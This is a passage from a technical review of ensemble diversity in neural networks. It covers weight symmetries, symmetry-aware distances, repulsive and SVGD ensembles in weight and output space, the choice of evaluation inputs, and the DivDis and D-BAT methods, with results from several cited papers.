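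The same trick works for low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a large model by training relatively few weights. They keep a weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a trained correction BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. As with two consecutive linear layers, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, changes the factors but not the correction. With r = 8 and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the factors have 65,536 weights, and only 64 independent directions leave the product unchanged. Moving along those directions can still put two equivalent adapters arbitrarily far apart.

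The distance ‖BA − B′A′‖ is unaffected by the drift. It takes little compute because its cross term is the trace of (BᵀB′)(A′Aᵀ), a product of two r-by-r matrices. It also requires no search for a matching and has a simple gradient, which makes it much more practical than matching for populations of fine-tuned models. However, it still compares corrections to the weights, and two different corrections can lead to the same decisions.

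### A thousand networks with their symmetries removed

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, measured how much symmetries distort comparisons between distributions of weights. They trained 1,000 networks independently on each of several image datasets and used these as a stand-in for the posterior, which they concede is debatable. They then drew 100 networks from each of several approximations that take less compute and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

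To remove the symmetries, they normalised each unit's weights and sorted the units in each layer by the value of their first weight, then repeated the calculation. Sorting takes much less computation than matching but is cruder. If two units have first weights of 0.50 and 0.51, a change of 0.02 in one of them can swap their places and make two nearly identical networks look far apart.

The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 networks, with discrepancies in thousandths. Each method starts from ten independently trained models. Dropout switches off random units, the Laplace method draws last-layer weights from a bell curve around their trained values, and variational training learns a bell curve for every weight. For comparison, a plain ensemble was 79.5% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 70.3% on TinyImageNet.

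| Image collection | Method | Discrepancy, raw | Discrepancy, symmetries removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | Laplace | 0.5 | 3.1 | 37.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Dropout | 4.3 | 1.8 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.6 | 4.3 | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.7 | 4.5 | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Variational | 6.1 | 5.6 | 66.5% |

On TinyImageNet, the Laplace networks looked almost perfect when measured on raw weights, and the dropout networks ranked well behind them. Yet the Laplace networks were about half as accurate as the plain ensemble. Removing the symmetries corrected this mistake by reversing the order. On CIFAR-100, however, the raw discrepancies already separated the two accurate methods from the poor one, and removing the symmetries nearly erased that separation. Laurent and colleagues found the link between these discrepancies and the detection of unfamiliar images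 unsatisfying.

They also tested whether the usual prior, a penalty on large weights, removes the rescaling symmetry by itself. Exactly one of a network's rescaled copies has the smallest sum of squared weights, and so the lowest penalty. Their small digit classifiers never reached that copy. In a network trained for five epochs, the part of the gradient pointing towards it averaged 0.002, while the whole gradient had an average length of about 1.3. The noise from training on small batches overwhelms such a small component.

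A network has many possible permuted copies, but plain ensembles rarely contain them, at least at the network size Laurent and colleagues tested. They compared the predictions of their 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks in pairs and found no sign that any two had learned the same function. Disagreement on familiar images barely varied from pair to pair, and it didn't predict disagreement on unfamiliar ones. However, two networks can differ slightly on thousands of images and still both classify by colour, and removing symmetries doesn't prevent this.

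### Networks whose units cannot trade places

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, avoid matching units by changing the architecture. Before training, they freeze a few of each unit's incoming weights at random values, choosing a different set of positions for every unit. Swapping two units would require moving frozen weights, which training cannot do. This works well only if the frozen values are large, for example with a typical size of 1 when trained weights are around 0.03. Every network in a comparison shares the same frozen weights, so their units line up from the start.

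An alternative leaves the weights free and replaces the usual activation function with

σ(x) = sigmoid(Fx) ∘ x

where F is a fixed random matrix and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Each unit's output now depends on a particular mixture of the others, so the units are no longer interchangeable. Lim and colleagues proved that this removes both permutation and rescaling. For frozen weights they proved only that permutations disappear, though they expect rescaling to disappear too.

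Frozen weights worked better than the new activation function in the experiments. With frozen weights, the loss along a straight line between independently trained networks was lower than between ordinary networks after matching. This held for digit classifiers, wide residual networks and networks that classify papers in a citation graph. The new activation function helped less than matching did. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights, also trained faster and performed better with fewer symmetries.

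Chernov and Novitskij (2025), in *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles*, asked whether freezing weights also improves ensembles. They used five datasets on house prices, bank customers who leave, incomes, product categories and handwritten digits. For each dataset and each of three layer widths, they trained 64 ordinary and 64 asymmetric networks and averaged the predictions of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of them. They repeated everything ten times. In the layers after the input layer, they froze three of each unit's incoming weights at widths 64 and 128 and four at width 256, or 1.6% to 4.7% of them.

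The asymmetric ensembles improved more over their own single networks than the ordinary ensembles did, and this advantage grew with the number of members. Part of the advantage may come from a lower starting point, because single asymmetric networks were sometimes worse than ordinary ones. But the asymmetric ensembles also tended to have better absolute accuracy or error. The results were inconclusive for mixtures of experts, in which another network decides how much weight each member gets.

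It isn't obvious why removing symmetries should help here. The members never interact, and the method doesn't measure the distance between them, so permuted copies cannot by themselves hurt the average. Freezing large random weights must have changed which functions the networks learned, perhaps by making the members more varied, but Chernov and Novitskij report only accuracy and error, not how much the members disagree. Their networks were also small, with at most 256 units per layer.

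### Low loss along a line, different functions at the ends

Two networks joined by a low-loss line can still be different solutions. In the colour and shape example, every point on the line between the two rules fits the training data perfectly, so the barrier is exactly zero. Yet the two rules classify every red square differently, and the midpoint outputs 0 on those squares, which favours neither class.

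A high barrier is no better evidence that two networks differ. The two-unit network (1, −1, 1, 2) and its swapped copy (−1, 1, 2, 1) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5), outputs 0 for every input.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, deliberately produced networks that were connected but different. They trained one residual network on CIFAR-100 for 40 epochs, then trained five copies further, each partly to imitate a different member of a plain ensemble. Random weighted averages of the five networks' weights were slightly more accurate than the networks themselves, so low-loss regions connected all of them. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 75.3% for a typical network to 77.6%, close to the plain ensemble's 78.2%. Accuracy would not have risen if the networks had all computed the same function, so they had learned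 different ones. Vision transformers showed the same pattern with a larger gap, reaching 58.7% against the plain ensemble's 59.9%.

The barrier therefore cannot replace a measurement of disagreement. Aligned distance, even with a perfect alignment, can be large between members that make the same decisions. For example, the plain sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no hidden units and no symmetries to remove, but the member (3, −2), which makes exactly the same decisions as the colour rule, is twice as far from it as the shape rule is. Removing symmetries merges only descriptions of exactly the same function, so different functions that lead to the same decisions remain separate.

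There is little direct evidence from real networks. Ito and colleagues' main experiments compare distance with barriers, not with disagreement between predictions. A proper test would be to match the networks in many pairs and check whether the distance remaining within each pair predicts how often the two disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Repulsion with an aligned distance

There appears to be no published method that matches units during training and repels members by the distance that remains, although some such work may exist. The kernel that D'Angelo and Fortuin use in weight space takes the raw distance. In principle the change is small. One would define

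d(wᵢ, wⱼ) = min over π of ‖wᵢ − π(wⱼ)‖

and push member i away from the nearest reordered copy of member j.

Computing time is a serious obstacle. Ten members form 45 pairs, so at five seconds per matching, the matching would add almost four minutes to each training step. Matching every member to a single reference takes only nine runs, but Lion and colleagues found that this leaves the other members poorly aligned with one another. *Git Re-Basin* also has a version for many networks that matches each one to the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may be a bad network, and merges networks in pairs instead. Pairwise merging suits people who want one merged network rather than a varied population.

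One could recompute the matching only occasionally, but Laurent and colleagues found that the sorted order of a ResNet-18's units kept changing while the learning rate was high. An old matching might therefore soon be wrong early in training, when the members' rules are still forming. Networks with frozen weights would need no matching, so they are the more promising candidates for an experiment.

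*On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) avoids matching by computing the kernel from the members' outputs. This handles every symmetry, known or unknown, because two sets of weights that compute the same function give the same outputs on any input.

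## Repulsion between outputs on the training inputs

Comparing members by their outputs avoids the problem of weight symmetries, but it requires choosing *evaluation inputs*, the inputs on which to compare them. The training examples are convenient because training already runs them through every member. D'Angelo and Fortuin tested this choice alongside their method for weights. They credit Wang, Ren and colleagues with moving SVGD from weights to outputs in 2019.

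### From outputs back to weights

Take a batch of B training inputs and write fᵢ for the list of member i's outputs on them. If members could move freely in output space, the earlier update would apply with f in place of w:

fᵢ ← fᵢ + ε [ ∇ log p(fᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) ]

The gradients are now with respect to the outputs. For each input in the batch, the second term gives the change in the member's output that would make it less like the other members' outputs.

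But a network's outputs can change only through its weights. The *Jacobian* J = ∂fᵢ/∂wᵢ is a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Multiplying a step in output space by the transposed Jacobian turns it into a step in weight space:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε Jᵀ [ ∇ log p(fᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) ]

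A weight moves a long way if it strongly affects the outputs that should change.

Nobody has to write out J. By the chain rule, Jᵀ∇k is just the gradient of the kernel with respect to the weights, which ordinary backpropagation computes. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, use this to write the repulsion as an extra term in each member's training loss:

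(β/N) · Σⱼ k(fᵢ, f̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ k(f̂ᵢ, f̂ⱼ)

Here N is the number of training examples, and a hat marks outputs that the software treats as constants. Only the unhatted fᵢ passes a gradient back to the weights, which reproduces the repulsive part of the update. Comparing outputs takes little computation. For a batch of 128 images and ten classes, each member has 1,280 outputs but may have millions of weights.

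SVGD on outputs averages the members' fit gradients, then carries the average back to member i's weights through that member's Jacobian alone. D'Angelo and Fortuin think this can be harmful because distances between outputs on a batch can be misleading. Their update doesn't average these gradients, but its repulsion still depends on the same distances.

### No force between colour and shape

The colour and shape rules give the same outputs on any batch of red circles, at (1, 1), and blue squares, at (−1, −1), so the distance between them is zero and no force pushes them apart. Small differences between members might break the tie.

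Write s = w₁ + w₂. A member outputs s on red circles and −s on blue squares, so on a batch with one of each, the rows of J are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For any step (r₁, r₂) in output space, the step in weight space is

Jᵀr = (r₁ − r₂, r₁ − r₂)

Both weights always change by the same amount, so repulsion can only raise or lower the sum s, which the labels have already fixed at 1. Moving from the colour rule to the shape rule requires raising one weight while lowering the other.

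The same thing happens in any network, at least for small steps. If a change v in the weights leaves every output on the batch unchanged, then Jv = 0, so v is orthogonal to any repulsive step Jᵀr. Repulsion between training outputs therefore doesn't move the weights along symmetries, but it also doesn't move them in other directions that the training data don't constrain.

The problem in this example is less severe in real networks. The same weights produce a network's outputs on training inputs and unfamiliar inputs, so pushing the training outputs apart slightly can change the outputs on unfamiliar inputs a lot. The Jacobian also changes as the weights change. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

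### Regression and classification on toy data

D'Angelo and Fortuin had their clearest success in fitting a curve. They drew 45 training points with x between 1.5 and 2.5 and another 45 between 4.5 and 6, labelled them x·sin x plus noise, and fitted fifty small networks to them. They compared the predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but samples the posterior of a small network well. In the gap between the two clusters, a plain ensemble, SVGD on weights and repulsion between weights all gave too narrow a range of predictions. Repulsion between outputs and SVGD on outputs both came close to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result.

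Comparing members at the training points spreads them out in the gap too, probably in part because the curves are continuous. If repulsion makes two curves differ slightly in height and slope at x = 2.5, they can be much further apart by x = 3.5. This works for inputs between or near the training data. It's less clear that it would work for a red square, where the two rules give opposite answers although they agree exactly on every training example.

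The next test was two-dimensional classification, with ensembles of 100 members and 200 training points in five clusters on a ring. The plain ensemble, the weight-space methods and SVGD on outputs were all overconfident far from the data, and only D'Angelo and Fortuin's own output repulsion stayed uncertain there. The members of the plain ensemble and the weight-space methods also seemed to collapse to the same classifier. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, which D'Angelo and Fortuin wrote with a third researcher in the same year, describes SVGD on outputs more favorably, as close to the reference on toy regression and classification. How well that method works therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

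### Image classification

D'Angelo and Fortuin then trained 50 feedforward networks on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images. They also trained 20 residual networks on the CIFAR-10 photos, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

They measured uncertainty in two ways. The *entropy* of the population's average prediction is high when that average spreads its probability over many classes, whether because members confidently contradict one another or because they are all unsure. *Disagreement* measures how far each member's predicted probabilities lie from the population's average, so it is zero when all members predict the same probabilities, even if they are all unsure.

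The detection scores in the table are again the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. The last column is the average disagreement on unfamiliar images divided by the average on ordinary test images. Both repulsive methods use the kernel density estimate. The population with varied penalties has no repulsion, and its members differ in how strongly training penalises large weights.

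| Training images | Population | Accuracy | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement | Disagreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Plain ensemble | 91.1% | 0.958 | 0.975 | 6.394 |
| Clothing | Weight repulsion | 91.2% | 0.960 | 0.970 | 6.379 |
| Clothing | Output repulsion | 91.3% | 0.971 | 0.980 | 6.887 |
| Clothing | SVGD on outputs | 89.9% | 0.956 | 0.975 | 6.531 |
| Clothing | Varied penalties | 91.2% | 0.968 | 0.981 | 7.059 |
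| CIFAR-10 | Plain ensemble | 85.6% | 0.843 | 0.736 | 1.667 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight repulsion | 85.9% | 0.838 | 0.735 | 1.661 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output repulsion | 84.9% | 0.791 | 0.758 | 1.749 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVGD on outputs | 84.5% | 0.783 | 0.712 | 1.624 |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied penalties | 84.7% | 0.789 | 0.743 | 1.690 |

Weight repulsion barely changed the disagreement ratio from that of the plain ensemble, as one would expect if symmetries and high dimensions let the weights move apart without much effect on the outputs. Output repulsion produced a small but real gain, raising the ratio by about 8% on clothing and 5% on the photos. On clothing, varying the penalty on large weights raised the ratio more, without any repulsion between members.

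A higher ratio is also weak evidence that members learned different rules. It rises if members disagree more on unfamiliar images or less on familiar ones. Members can also disagree by this measure while choosing the same label, as when one gives a picture a 60% chance of being a sandal and another gives it 95%.

On clothing, output repulsion improved the detection of unfamiliar images by both entropy and disagreement, without loss of accuracy. On the photos, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.9%, and detection by entropy fell from 0.843 to 0.791. Detection by disagreement improved from 0.736 to 0.758, but the plain ensemble's entropy was still better at detecting unfamiliar images.

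### Why the fit gets worse

Training fits every member to the labels, while output repulsion pushes the members' outputs apart on the same inputs. Where the labels are clear, members can differ only if some of them fit worse. If a training photo plainly shows a dog, for example, the single best prediction is a probability of 1 for "dog". If one member gives 0.99 and another gives 0.80, they differ only because the second fits worse, with a loss of 0.22 compared with 0.01.

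The median rule keeps this pressure on however closely the members agree, because it shrinks the kernel's width along with the distances. In the colour and shape example, take two members whose sums s lie on either side of 1, a distance Δ apart. Let the N training labels contain noise of standard deviation σ, and ignore the prior. The fit pulls each member back with a force of NΔ/(2σ²). With two members, the median rule fixes their similarity at 1/2, which makes the push between them about 0.46/Δ. This push grows without limit as Δ shrinks. The two forces balance at

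Δ ≈ 0.96 σ/√N

If σ is 0.5, the members settle about 0.1 apart with 25 examples and 0.01 apart with 2,500. That spread is reasonable for s, because noisy labels leave an uncertainty of about σ/√N in it. But the data nearly determine s, and the calculation doesn't involve the members' outputs on red squares, w₁ − w₂.

This underfitting could also explain why detection by entropy got worse on the photos. If repulsion makes members less sure about familiar photos, those photos become harder to tell from unfamiliar ones. For the plain ensemble, average entropy was 2.24 times as high on house numbers as on ordinary test photos, but only 1.97 times as high with output repulsion.

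Some of the lost accuracy may come from the learning rate. D'Angelo and Fortuin tuned it separately for each method, and on the photos output repulsion ran at half the plain ensemble's rate for the same number of steps. But later comparisons with repulsion between representations and between input gradients also found underfitting, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Different scores, same probabilities

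The scores that softmax turns into probabilities are called *logits*. As with the classifier heads earlier, adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor eᶜ cancels:

e^(z₁ + c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^(z₁) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Logits of (2, 0, −2) and (12, 10, 8) both give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, yet they are 17.3 apart. Logits of (0, 2, −2) give a different predicted class but are only 2.83 from (2, 0, −2). So if the kernel compares logits, the redundant diversity that output distance was supposed to remove comes back.

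Members can easily drift apart in their logits without changing their fit to the labels, because adding c to every bias in the last layer shifts all the logits by c on every input. Only the prior's penalty on large weights limits this drift.

The drift also weakens the repulsion between different decisions. For example, the logits (10, 12, 8) pick a different class from (2, 0, −2), but they also include a shift of 10 in every logit. The squared distance between the two is 308, of which the shift accounts for 300. Under the median rule, the kernel's width grows in proportion to the squared distance, so the part of the force that acts on the difference in decisions is 38.5 times weaker than it would be without the shift.

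Subtracting each member's average logit before comparing removes the problem, but other differences that don't change the predicted class still count. For example, doubling the logits (2, 0, −2) to (4, 0, −4) only raises the top probability from 0.87 to 0.98. The distance between them is again 2.83, the same as the distance to the logits that pick a different class.

Comparing probabilities instead of logits also cancels the shift, but the repulsion is weak when members are confident, whether they agree or disagree. This is because the slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

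### What remains of the Bayesian guarantee

A repulsive ensemble in weight space samples the posterior when it has infinitely many members. D'Angelo and Fortuin write the same flow equation for functions, and the formal argument still holds. Working with functions also has an advantage, because the posterior no longer contains many copies of each function. However, they go too far in their appendix when they state that different functions always have different posterior probabilities. In the colour and shape example, both rules fit the labels perfectly and have weights of the same size, so they are equally probable under a Gaussian prior.

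The practical algorithm departs from the ideal flow in several ways, beginning with the prior. The update needs the gradient of log p(f), where p(f) is the prior probability of a function f. People usually put the prior on weights, which implies a prior on functions that has no usable formula. D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate its gradient from samples, which adds another approximation. They could instead choose a prior directly on functions, such as a Gaussian process, whose gradient has an exact formula, but this would change the posterior that the members sample.

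Bahl and colleagues' version avoids the problem by leaving the prior on the weights and applying only the repulsion to outputs. In the colour and shape example, the prior then pulls w₁ − w₂ towards zero, and neither the fit nor the repulsion counteracts it. Every member would move towards w₁ = w₂ and so output 0 on red squares, even though the data don't determine that output. The true posterior leaves w₁ − w₂ as uncertain as it was before any data arrived.

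With D'Angelo and Fortuin's prior on functions, w₁ − w₂ would instead keep its starting value, because that prior also acts only through the outputs on the batch. The members would still disagree about red squares, but their random initialization alone would determine how much.

This suggests a second explanation for the success in one-dimensional regression. All the networks there started as random draws from the prior on weights. The weight-space methods kept applying that prior during training, which shrinks whatever the data don't constrain. The output-space methods replaced it with a prior on batch outputs. Some of the spread between the clusters may therefore be left over from the random starts rather than caused by the repulsion. A population with the new prior and β = 0 would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

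Using a batch adds a further approximation. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* defines the distance between two members as an average over the data distribution and estimates it from a batch, so a larger batch gives a better estimate. But if red squares never occur in the data, they don't contribute to the average. The colour and shape rules would then be at distance zero even with an infinite batch, and only evaluating them on other inputs could separate them.

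The Jacobian also changes the flow. If the ideal step in output space is v, the step in weight space is Jᵀv, and the outputs actually move by JJᵀv. For a fixed batch and infinitely many members, substituting this into the earlier formula for the divergence gives

dKL/dt = −∫ ρ ‖Jᵀv‖² df

This is never positive, so the mismatch with the posterior on those outputs can't grow. But it can stop shrinking too early if Jᵀv is zero while v is not. That happens when the network can't change its outputs independently, as with red circles and blue squares, whose outputs are always opposite. In practice each step also uses a new batch, so no single divergence keeps falling. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave the effect of the Jacobian to future work.

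*On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* concedes that an output kernel gives no strict guarantee of reaching the posterior over weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. It argues that the kernel will still almost always distinguish ensemble members at the start of training, since each function corresponds to only a finite number of weight settings. That premise is false for ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights gives a continuous curve of settings that all produce the same function. The paper's stronger reply is that it aims for a varied set of functions, so sampling the weights exactly matters less. But even in the ideal limit, the output kernel's guarantee covers only the members' outputs on the chosen batch, so it offers little help with unfamiliar inputs.

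### Physics and astronomy, where data are plentiful

Particle physicists have used output repulsion for regression. A scattering *amplitude* helps to determine how likely colliding particles are to produce a given result. Calculating amplitudes exactly is slow, so physicists train networks to approximate them and want to know how far to trust each prediction. Bahl and colleagues trained networks using a collection of 1.1 million calculated amplitudes for collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and a gluon.

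In that setup the repulsive kernel had "hardly any impact". The networks predict both an amplitude and its uncertainty, and it made no difference whether the repulsion acted on the log-likelihood or on the two predictions separately. With 128 members, the spread of the predictions gave a well-calibrated estimate of the uncertainty from limited data. A Bayesian network trained on the full dataset underestimated that uncertainty by about a factor of two. If the kernel hardly matters, the good calibration presumably comes from training many networks rather than from the repulsion between them.

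Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, tested when repulsion matters. They varied its strength β from 0 to 10 and the training set from about 13,000 to 880,000 examples, and trained every combination five times. Changing β affected the predicted uncertainties only when the training set was small. Above roughly 100,000 examples, even going from no repulsion to ten times the Bayesian value made no visible difference. One would expect this because the repulsion term in the loss carries a factor of 1/N, so with enough examples the labels largely determine the members' outputs on the training inputs.

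In the same study, small networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units strongly overestimated the largest amplitudes. Repulsion didn't remove this error, and averaging didn't either, because every member shared it. Networks trained one at a time also showed a bias. Training ten times longer didn't help, but larger networks, with three layers of 128 units, reduced the error by up to a factor of 100. The small networks all lacked the capacity to fit the curve, so their agreement on large amplitudes was not evidence that they were right.

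Output repulsion has helped slightly more in astronomy. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate real events such as supernovae from artefacts in telescope images. They trained on about 95,000 examples and tested on 4,820 detections that people had checked. Compared with a plain ensemble, output repulsion lowered the log loss from 0.314 to 0.308 and the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.0535 to 0.0511.

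They also checked whether uncertainty was higher for images that are harder to classify for physical reasons, and repulsion did slightly worse. With repulsion, the correlation between uncertainty and signal quality weakened from −0.290 to −0.271, and for supernovae, the correlation between uncertainty and time from peak brightness fell from 0.221 to 0.198. A method that needed less computation was better calibrated than either population, with a log loss of 0.292 and a calibration error of 0.0375. It used just two networks, each of which chose training examples for the other, and switched off random units to get several predictions from each.

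## Repulsion between outputs on unlabelled inputs

The colour and shape rules differ only on red squares and blue circles, so output distance can separate them only if the evaluation inputs include some of these. The extra inputs don't need labels, because repulsion compares members with one another rather than with a correct answer.

Repulsion on the training inputs can only raise or lower both weights together, but adding a single unlabelled red square is enough to change the direction of the force. A member's output on the red square is w₁ − w₂, so the Jacobian gains the row (1, −1), and a repulsive step of size r on that output changes the weights by (r, −r). The weights still sum to 1, so the fit to the labels doesn't change.

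Some researchers use unlabelled inputs to estimate uncertainty better, and others use them to find rival rules. Both have to decide where to get the inputs.

### What the choice of inputs does to uncertainty

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, compared several sources of evaluation inputs. They trained an image network, froze it and put ten linear heads on its last hidden layer. Each training step fitted the heads to a batch of labelled images and used an output kernel to push them apart on a separate batch of evaluation inputs.

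The table shows Steger and colleagues' results for a wide residual network trained on the CIFAR-10 photos. The numbers are detection scores, as in earlier tables, so random guessing would give 0.5. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain photos of other objects. Steger and colleagues made the shuffled images by cutting the training photos into patches and rearranging them, which destroys the shapes. The ranges cover two patch settings.

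| Evaluation inputs | TinyImageNet | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain heads) | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 training photos | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.420 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| TinyImageNet photos | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.942 |
| Textures | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.956 |
| Shuffled training photos | 0.842–0.864 | 0.847–0.859 | 0.874–0.908 |
| None (five full networks) | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.942 |

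When the heads were repelled on the training photos, every score in the table fell to less than 0.5, which means the heads disagreed more about familiar photos than about unfamiliar ones. This problem can't be detected from accuracy. When Steger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead and repelled the heads on its training photos, accuracy was 80.56%, compared with 80.58% for plain heads, but the score on textures fell from 0.856 to 0.515.

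Repulsion on photos from other collections helped, and with CIFAR-100 photos the ten heads roughly matched five full networks. Repulsion on shuffled patches did worse than no repulsion on most of the unfamiliar collections. On house numbers, the score fell from 0.926 to 0.911 with one patch setting and to 0.779 with the other. Steger and colleagues write that shuffling achieves "similar quality" to real OOD images, which fits their results on handwritten digits better. In that experiment, they measured how well the heads separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits. Plain heads scored 0.962, heads repelled on shuffled patches scored between 0.977 and 0.991, and heads repelled on images of handwritten letters scored 0.995. Shuffled photos may do worse because they keep the colours and textures of the originals, so heads that disagree about them may also disagree about the originals.

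Diversity on one kind of image doesn't always carry over to others. In a supplementary test with a smaller network, repulsion on house numbers raised the detection score for house numbers from 0.931 to 0.991 but lowered it for CIFAR-100 photos from 0.888 to 0.871. With repulsion on random noise, the heads detected noise perfectly, but their score for house numbers fell to 0.897. Repulsion on textures improved the detection of house numbers, but the reverse was not true.

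Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, also found the method sensitive to its settings. To fit a noisy sine curve well, the heads needed a particular activation function and careful tuning of two other settings, including the repulsion strength. Plain ensembles of about ten networks worked with several activation functions. Klein writes that repulsion between the heads' weights was the strongest version of the method, but the digit results he reproduces contradict this because weight repulsion scored 0.962, the same as plain heads. Last-layer repulsion's main advantage is that it needs very little extra computation. Ten heads added 2.7% to the arithmetic of a small digit classifier, and on one embedded processor they took 2.96 milliseconds per batch, compared with 25.49 for ten separate networks.

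Another way to get evaluation inputs is to add noise to the training inputs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, DENN, that does this. DENN trains a reference network g once, then uses the usual kernel to push each member away from g on the noisy inputs. The idea is that disagreement at the edge of the training data will spread to inputs further out.

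In the colour and shape example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns a red circle into (1 + e₁, 1 + e₂), on which the two rules differ by e₁ − e₂, typically about 0.14. On a red square they differ by 2. The noisy input still pulls the weights in a useful direction, and a linear rule that differs there must also differ on red squares. But a flexible network can disagree near the training data and still agree on red squares. DENN also doesn't push the members away from one another, so two of them can learn the same alternative to g.

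Danesh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their ensemble consists of critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. The critics learn accurate estimates in an ordinary simulator, while a penalty keeps each one from fitting its own training targets in a simulator with altered physics, such as a different mass for the robot. If the critics disagree on a small sample of data from the real setting, Danesh and colleagues widen the range of simulated physics and train further before deploying the policy. They treat disagreement as a warning that the setting is unfamiliar and don't look for policies with different aims.

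None of these experiments contains rival rules that fit the labels equally well, so they can't show whether repulsion finds such rules.

### Independent predictions and opposite predictions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, set out to find the rival rules themselves. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads. Every head has to fit the labelled data, and on a separate set of unlabelled inputs, every pair of heads has to make predictions that are statistically independent. The training loss measures dependence by *mutual information*, the divergence between the joint distribution of the two predictions and what it would be if they were independent:

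I = KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) )

If an unlabelled set contains equal numbers of red circles, blue squares, red squares and blue circles, and each member gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it prefers, the mutual information between the colour rule and a copy of itself is 0.60. The mutual information between the colour rule and the shape rule is 0, because knowing one rule's output doesn't help to predict the other's.

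Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a classifier and its reverse disagree on every input even though they use the same features. The mutual information between the colour rule and its reverse is 0.60, the same as between the colour rule and a copy of itself.

A head can trivially achieve independence from all other heads by giving the same answer for every unlabelled input, because a constant answer carries no information. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add a term that penalises a head if the overall proportions of its predicted labels differ from an expected distribution, such as the one in the labelled data.

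Pagliardini and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced the method D-BAT. They argue that nobody knows in advance which rule will be right on OOD data, so the members should spread out as far as possible over the rules that fit the training data. One of them should then be close to the right rule. For two classes, D-BAT adds this loss on each unlabelled input:

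−log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two members assign to the positive class, and the expression in brackets is the chance that they would disagree if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first member gives a red square p₁ = 0.9. If p₂ is also 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If p₂ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Training therefore pushes the second member towards the other label.

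The D-BAT loss reflects whether two members choose the same label more closely than a kernel on raw outputs does. On a red square, the colour rule outputs 1, the shape rule outputs −1, and the member (3, −2) outputs 5. The colour rule's output is closer to the shape rule's, even though the colour rule and (3, −2) choose the same label. The standard logistic function converts the outputs 1 and 5 to probabilities of 0.731 and 0.993. The D-BAT loss is then 1.30 for the colour rule and (3, −2), but 0.50 for the colour and shape rules.

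The loss gives the second member no push when p₁ = 0.5, because the bracket is then 0.5 whatever p₂ is, and the loss stays at 0.69. This is a real risk in D-BAT because it trains its members one after another. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that when neither rule is much simpler than the other, ordinary training tends to find a boundary between them. In the colour and shape example, that boundary belongs to the member with w₁ = w₂, which outputs 0 on every red square and so gives each one a probability of exactly 0.5.

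### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers check whether members learn different rules by training them on a labelled set in which an irrelevant feature, the shortcut, predicts the label perfectly. They then test the members on *mixed inputs*, where the shortcut and the true label conflict.

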